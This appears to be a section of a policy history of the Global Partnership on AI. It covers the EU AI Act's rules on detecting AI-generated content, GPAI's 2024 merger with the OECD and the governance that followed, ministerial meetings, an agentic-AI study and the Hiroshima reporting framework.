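Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, finalised in 2024, regulates AI-generated content. It resembles the proposal in some respects but not others. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) quotes the provision in full.

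| Question | GPAI experts' proposal, July 2023 | AI Act, Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | Developers of new state-of-the-art models | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text |
| Must they mark the output? | Optional, as one possible method | Yes, in a machine-readable format |
| Must the output be detectable? | Yes, and developers must demonstrate this before release | Yes, with reliability as far as technically feasible |
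| Must the public get a free detector? | Yes | No such requirement in the article |

Both texts place responsibility on the company behind the generator. Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is a closer match because it lists "logging methods" among the acceptable techniques. The GPAI team had favoured logging and considered it neglected. But the team took the idea from other researchers, whom it credited, so the Act's drafters could have taken it from them too.

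Calls to mark AI output were also common by mid-2023. The experts' report cites an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked for watermarking and systems for tracing where content came from. The experts thought their proposal was different because it made detection a condition of release. Article 50(2) does not include that condition.

Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, co-wrote GPAI's proposal, and both testified at a US Senate hearing on AI before President Biden issued his executive order in October 2023. Knott and colleagues report that much of the hearing concerned ways to identify AI-generated content. They do not report that either man presented the proposal, and both were prominent enough to be invited for their own work. Biden's order asked officials to study detection and labelling and to issue guidance, but it did not require companies to provide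 detectors. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Knott and colleagues write that their proposal, "along with some allied efforts", was influential in shaping the new rules. They claim less than Martinez because they share the credit, but they too are judging their own work. In their account of the AI Act, they do not identify a legislator who used the proposal, an amendment based on it or a meeting where it changed the text. The experts may have helped to make detection a familiar idea in Brussels and Washington, but no independent confirmation has emerged that their work entered the law.

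The EU AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 December to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, according to the software vendor Eden AI's *EU AI Act labelling rules for AI generated content* (2026). An EU code of practice now makes the requirements of Article 50(2) concrete for the first time. Verfassungsblog (2026) finds the code sensible in several respects but rejects Article 50(2)'s premise that detection is a technical problem with a general solution, arguing that the right approach depends on context and politics.

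That criticism also applies to the 2023 proposal, which left developers to find a detector that worked. By 2024 its authors expected a continuing contest between people who build detectors and people who evade them. They had also begun to ask who should have to use the detectors, and recommended new duties for media companies and possibly for search engines.

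## Joining the OECD and redefining the mission, 2024 to 2026

GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work because an agreement was running out. The OECD housed GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that ran until December 2023. Members failed to agree on a replacement that year and extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, while they looked for a permanent one. The concept note that GPAI prepared in June 2024, which became the basis of the merger, records the failure to agree but does not explain it.

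### Choosing the OECD

A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May 2024. By March it had narrowed the options to two. GPAI could keep its governance and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body on 7 March. It asked for a design that would keep GPAI's identity, include more countries and make it easier to work with the experts.

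The concept note gives no reasons for rejecting an outside secretariat, but cost and time probably counted against it. Each member was contributing €54,000 a year to the existing secretariat, or about €1.6 million in total if all 29 paid. A separate organisation would have needed a legal home and staff within four months, and probably much more money.

The final approval was hurried. Officials agreed the text on 26 June, ministers had until 28 June to comment in writing, and silence counted as consent. The hosting arrangement expired on 30 June. Members announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July, convened by India as GPAI's chair, according to GOV.SI's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024). The merged partnership began with 44 countries, six of them outside the OECD. The OECD lists these six as Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia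 and Singapore.

### What the merger could fix

Brookings made a detailed case for the merger in September 2024. It blamed GPAI's troubles on a weak structure, an unstable budget and a mission that experts and governments understood differently, and it expected the merger to correct all three.

The argument about structure is persuasive, because under the old arrangement experts' drafts had no sure way of reaching the officials who handled a subject. The merger brought the OECD's existing Working Party on AI Governance, where national officials discuss AI policy, into the partnership. Brookings expected this to give GPAI's work a "direct channel" into policy recommendations and OECD soft law, meaning non-binding standards such as the AI Principles. According to GPAI, the government participants in the new expert community are often the people who design and run national AI strategies.

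Brookings also noted that while GPAI's experts and governments disagreed about their task, the OECD had produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking AI incidents. Experts who wanted their work to have an effect had gone to the OECD.

The merger secured funding for policy analysis but not for the applied projects that were GPAI's original purpose. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the secretariat, and countries outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year. But the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo still depend on funding from their own governments, and the merger did not make it easier for other countries to contribute to them. The applied projects' finances therefore remain as uncertain as before.

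Brookings praises the OECD for letting outside groups take part in meetings, see most documents and talk directly with governments, but does not discuss what GPAI's experts stood to lose. They had held votes, whereas the OECD gives outside groups only a right to be heard. The 2019 *Nature* editorial had called for the planned panel to be protected from undue influence, and by that standard the merger was a step backwards. But the experts' earlier freedom had not led to a documented change in any government's policy. Giving up some independence for better access to officials could be reasonable if the officials use what they hear.

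### Who decides now

The Plenary is the partnership's main working body. It meets at least twice a year and approves the work programme, the budget, new members and publications. All member governments take part on an equal footing, whether or not they belong to the OECD, and decide by consensus. Business, civil society, trade unions, the technical community, the three centres and the co-chairs of the expert working groups attend as observers.

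Ministers meet in the Council, which sets the general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions. The same outside groups attend at senior level. Between Plenaries, a Steering Group of interested governments and outside representatives prepares proposals but cannot make decisions.

The expert community combines GPAI's Multistakeholder Expert Group with the OECD's network of AI experts. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* puts the community's size at over 500 people, more than three times the 150 experts GPAI had in 2023.

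| Question | GPAI before July 2024 | Integrated partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Where could experts vote alongside governments? | Steering Committee, with half the seats | Nowhere |
| Who leads the steering body? | Chairs of the Council and the expert group, jointly | Chair or co-chairs of the Plenary, who represent governments |
| How do people become experts? | Members nominate them or they nominate themselves; governments appoint | Members nominate them or the secretariat invites them |
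| Who approves a publication in GPAI's name? | The experts leading the project | The Plenary, by consensus |

The experts gained a place at every level of the organisation but lost their vote. In the first Steering Group, three centre representatives and the co-chairs of ten expert groups sat with 15 countries and the European Union. The experts could propose projects and agenda items, but they could no longer block proposals, as they had been able to on the old Steering Committee.

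Because GPAI works by consensus, a single member can hold up a report that all the others support. This protects smaller countries, as well as those outside the OECD, which might otherwise have been junior partners. But a report critical of one member's policy would also need that member's consent to appear in GPAI's name.

The budget process limits members' equal footing. The partnership approves its own budget, but that budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, which the OECD's own members adopt.

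### How a report on AI agents took shape

The concept note sets out how an expert subject becomes a GPAI report:

1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group and then the Plenary comment on the outline.
3. The secretariat writes the report in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary comments again, or approves the report and releases it for publication with the GPAI and OECD logos.

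This lets governments see the work early enough to ask for something they need, as the experts urged in 2022. Under the same procedure, the secretariat takes over the writing from the experts.

A project on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision, illustrates much of the procedure. In June 2025 the secretariat told the Plenary that it was preparing the project with the Tokyo centre, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). In November the secretariat included the project in the proposed work plan for 2026. At a workshop that week, the centre presented its plan to collect examples of agents in use, and the experts suggested covering more countries and subjects, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025).

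The centre then interviewed companies and other organisations in several countries. Its head, Yuko Harayama, reported the findings to the Plenary in June 2026, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026). By 1 December the OECD had published *Agentic AI in Organisations: Early Insights from Practitioner Interviews*, which the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* describes as a study of how organisations develop and use agents in practice. The Tokyo interviews very likely went into this study, because its subject and method closely match theirs.

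Member governments heard about this project at three Plenaries, which is firmer evidence of contact between experts and officials than exists for most of GPAI's earlier projects. The OECD also published a working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares existing definitions of agents with the OECD's definition of an AI system. A ministry drafting rules for agents could use both documents, but there is no record yet of one doing so. The report came up to 18 months after the announcement of the preparations, which is a long time given how fast AI agents change.

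Annex A of the concept note sets out a separate route for experts who want to keep control of their text. They inform the members of their proposal through the secretariat, and the members have three weeks to comment. The annex does not specify whether an objection would stop the project. The results appear under an affiliated brand with its own logo, and the partnership's budget does not fund the work. An expert team would therefore struggle to get the Plenary's backing while keeping full control of its conclusions.

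The affiliated brand became "GPAI Associated Projects". In practice these projects are closer to the main programme than the annex suggests, because the secretariat presented them alongside the GPAI projects in the proposed work plan at the November 2025 Plenary.

### Belgrade, Bratislava and New Delhi

The Council met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, three weeks after the first Plenary. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), ministers confirmed that the body's name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". They promised further analysis on subjects including employment, intellectual property and biotechnology, and looked forward to admitting developing countries.

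The summary record from GPAI (2025) gives an early example of how consensus works. Someone suggested that the declaration refer to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a standard backed by a much wider membership. The members did not all agree, so the chair proposed keeping to the negotiated text.

Several delegations also wanted GPAI to strengthen its commitment to the multistakeholder approach. The annexed list of delegation heads for the meeting, the first ministerial after the merger, includes representatives of business, trade unions and the technical community, but none of civil society, which was already a small minority among GPAI's experts. The list covers only confirmed heads and may not include everyone who attended.

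Ministers agreed in Belgrade to meet next in Bratislava. The Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025) describes Slovakia's plans for a GPAI summit on 25 and 26 November 2025. The summit would include a ministerial Council, a "Bratislava Declaration" to guide the work for 2026, and a session on the SAFE project.

An AI event took place in Bratislava on those dates, but it was probably not the planned GPAI summit. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes a Bratislava AI Forum made up of a high-level summit on AI, a meeting of education ministers and an OECD forum on education. It does not mention a GPAI Council, though it might have left one out because its interest is in education. But the OECD's list of Council declarations ends with Belgrade, and when ministers met in February 2026 they cited the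 Belgrade declaration as their guide. If a Council met in Bratislava, it issued no declaration. No public explanation for the change of plan has appeared.

The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. It issued a summary instead of a declaration. In the summary (GPAI, 2026), ministers credited the partnership with building "important bridges between research and AI policy development", but they named no policy that the research had influenced.

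Most of the projects that ministers singled out build on the OECD's existing policy work. They include tracking national AI policies, collecting data on computing power and investment, expanding a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and studying AI agents and AI in agriculture. Ministers also wanted a toolkit to help governments around the world write AI policy, and the OECD has since released a first version under GPAI's name. According to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*, it helps officials identify priorities and compare other countries' approaches. Unlike most of GPAI's earlier outputs, the toolkit is aimed directly at policymakers, but it is too new for anyone to judge its effect.

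Malta and Saudi Arabia joined at the New Delhi meeting, bringing the partnership to 46 countries and the European Union. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, and its admission fits poorly with GPAI's origins. The United States had joined in 2020 to help democracies counter China's use of AI, and the Belgrade declaration reaffirmed "values of democracy". The OECD also requires applicants to show a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights". New members need consensus, so no existing member blocked Saudi Arabia. Governments that want GPAI to include more of the world may consider this an acceptable compromise, but each such admission makes it harder to describe the partnership as a group of countries with shared political values.

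### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD built a framework through which organisations report how they apply the code. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the framework launched in February 2025, 25 reports were published that year, and a simpler second version followed in May 2026.

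The questions cover seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and ways of showing where content came from. The second version combines tick-boxes with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations follow a practice and see what each one does. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026.

Such a system can reveal gaps in how organisations assess AI agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. The OECD found that only eight describe assessing the whole system around the model, including the tools, data and other software an agent can reach. An agent with access to a company's payments can do damage that a test of the model alone would miss, so regulators would have good reason to ask about that gap.

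These figures cannot be taken as typical of the industry. Reporting is voluntary, so organisations with little to show can choose not to take part, and those that report are describing their own practices.

The framework's use is nevertheless better documented than that of the expert projects of 2020 to 2023. Governments asked for it, the OECD built it, and companies filled it in. Since the merger it has also counted as GPAI's work, and ministers listed it among their priorities in New Delhi. But it brings into company practice a policy that governments had already agreed on, whereas GPAI's founders had also wanted experts' practical work to shape new policy.

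### The centres and the path back to policy

The three centres now describe their contribution much as governments had wanted from the start. According to the OECD's page about them, they "translate policy into practice" through applied projects. Policy analysis now goes through the Plenary and most practical projects go to the centres, which settles the old dispute over the experts' role largely on the governments' terms.

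The same page gives the number of GPAI Associated Projects for 2026 as nine, but it describes seven, under a heading that promises highlights:

- mentoring for teams that put responsible AI systems into use
- a roadmap for sharing government data
- VIADUCT, on access to data for training AI
- a network of laboratories studying AI at work
- student communities on three continents
- datasets and models for different languages and cultures
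- "living labs", an online platform for testing and sharing good practice

The last two grew out of an innovation workshop in Tokyo in May 2025, which drew over 170 participants, according to the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI*. Both became projects within a year of the workshop.

The next workshop, in Rio de Janeiro on 19 and 20 May 2026, was the first outside the centres' home cities. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) reports 75 participants from more than fifteen countries. IIA-LNCC's *Rio de Janeiro Hosted the GPAI Innovation Workshop 2026* (2026), from the Brazilian organisers, reports about 60 and mentions 27 Brazilian researchers and experts, so the two figures may cover different groups.

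Participants worked on AI literacy, cooperation between countries, the use of local knowledge in research, and cultural diversity in training data. According to NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026), task forces were to turn their proposals into concept notes for the 2027 work plan, which the Plenary would discuss in December 2026. This schedule allowed about seven months from idea to decision, whereas under the old timetable the experts had begun collecting ideas ten months before the Council's decision.

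National funding still influences the agenda. CEIMIA describes the Rio subjects as reflecting Canadian priorities and intends to align its future work with Canada's forthcoming AI strategy. This is understandable, since Canada pays for the centre, and it gives at least one government a reason to use the work. It also revives the old complaint that countries hosting the centres have more influence over the projects than other members do.

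GPAI still has formal ways for practical work to inform policy. The centres' page describes the associated projects as informing GPAI's policy discussions, and the centre directors report on them to the Plenary. Under GPAI's concept note, the Plenary can also take up an expert project, approve the results and publish them as its own. No procedure requires the Plenary to consider doing so, and members do not have to respond to the directors' reports. The Tokyo centre's interviews reached an official audience because the centre worked with the secretariat on a GPAI project from the start. The associated projects have no such arrangement, and none of the seven project descriptions mentions a policy that a government has adopted or changed as a result.
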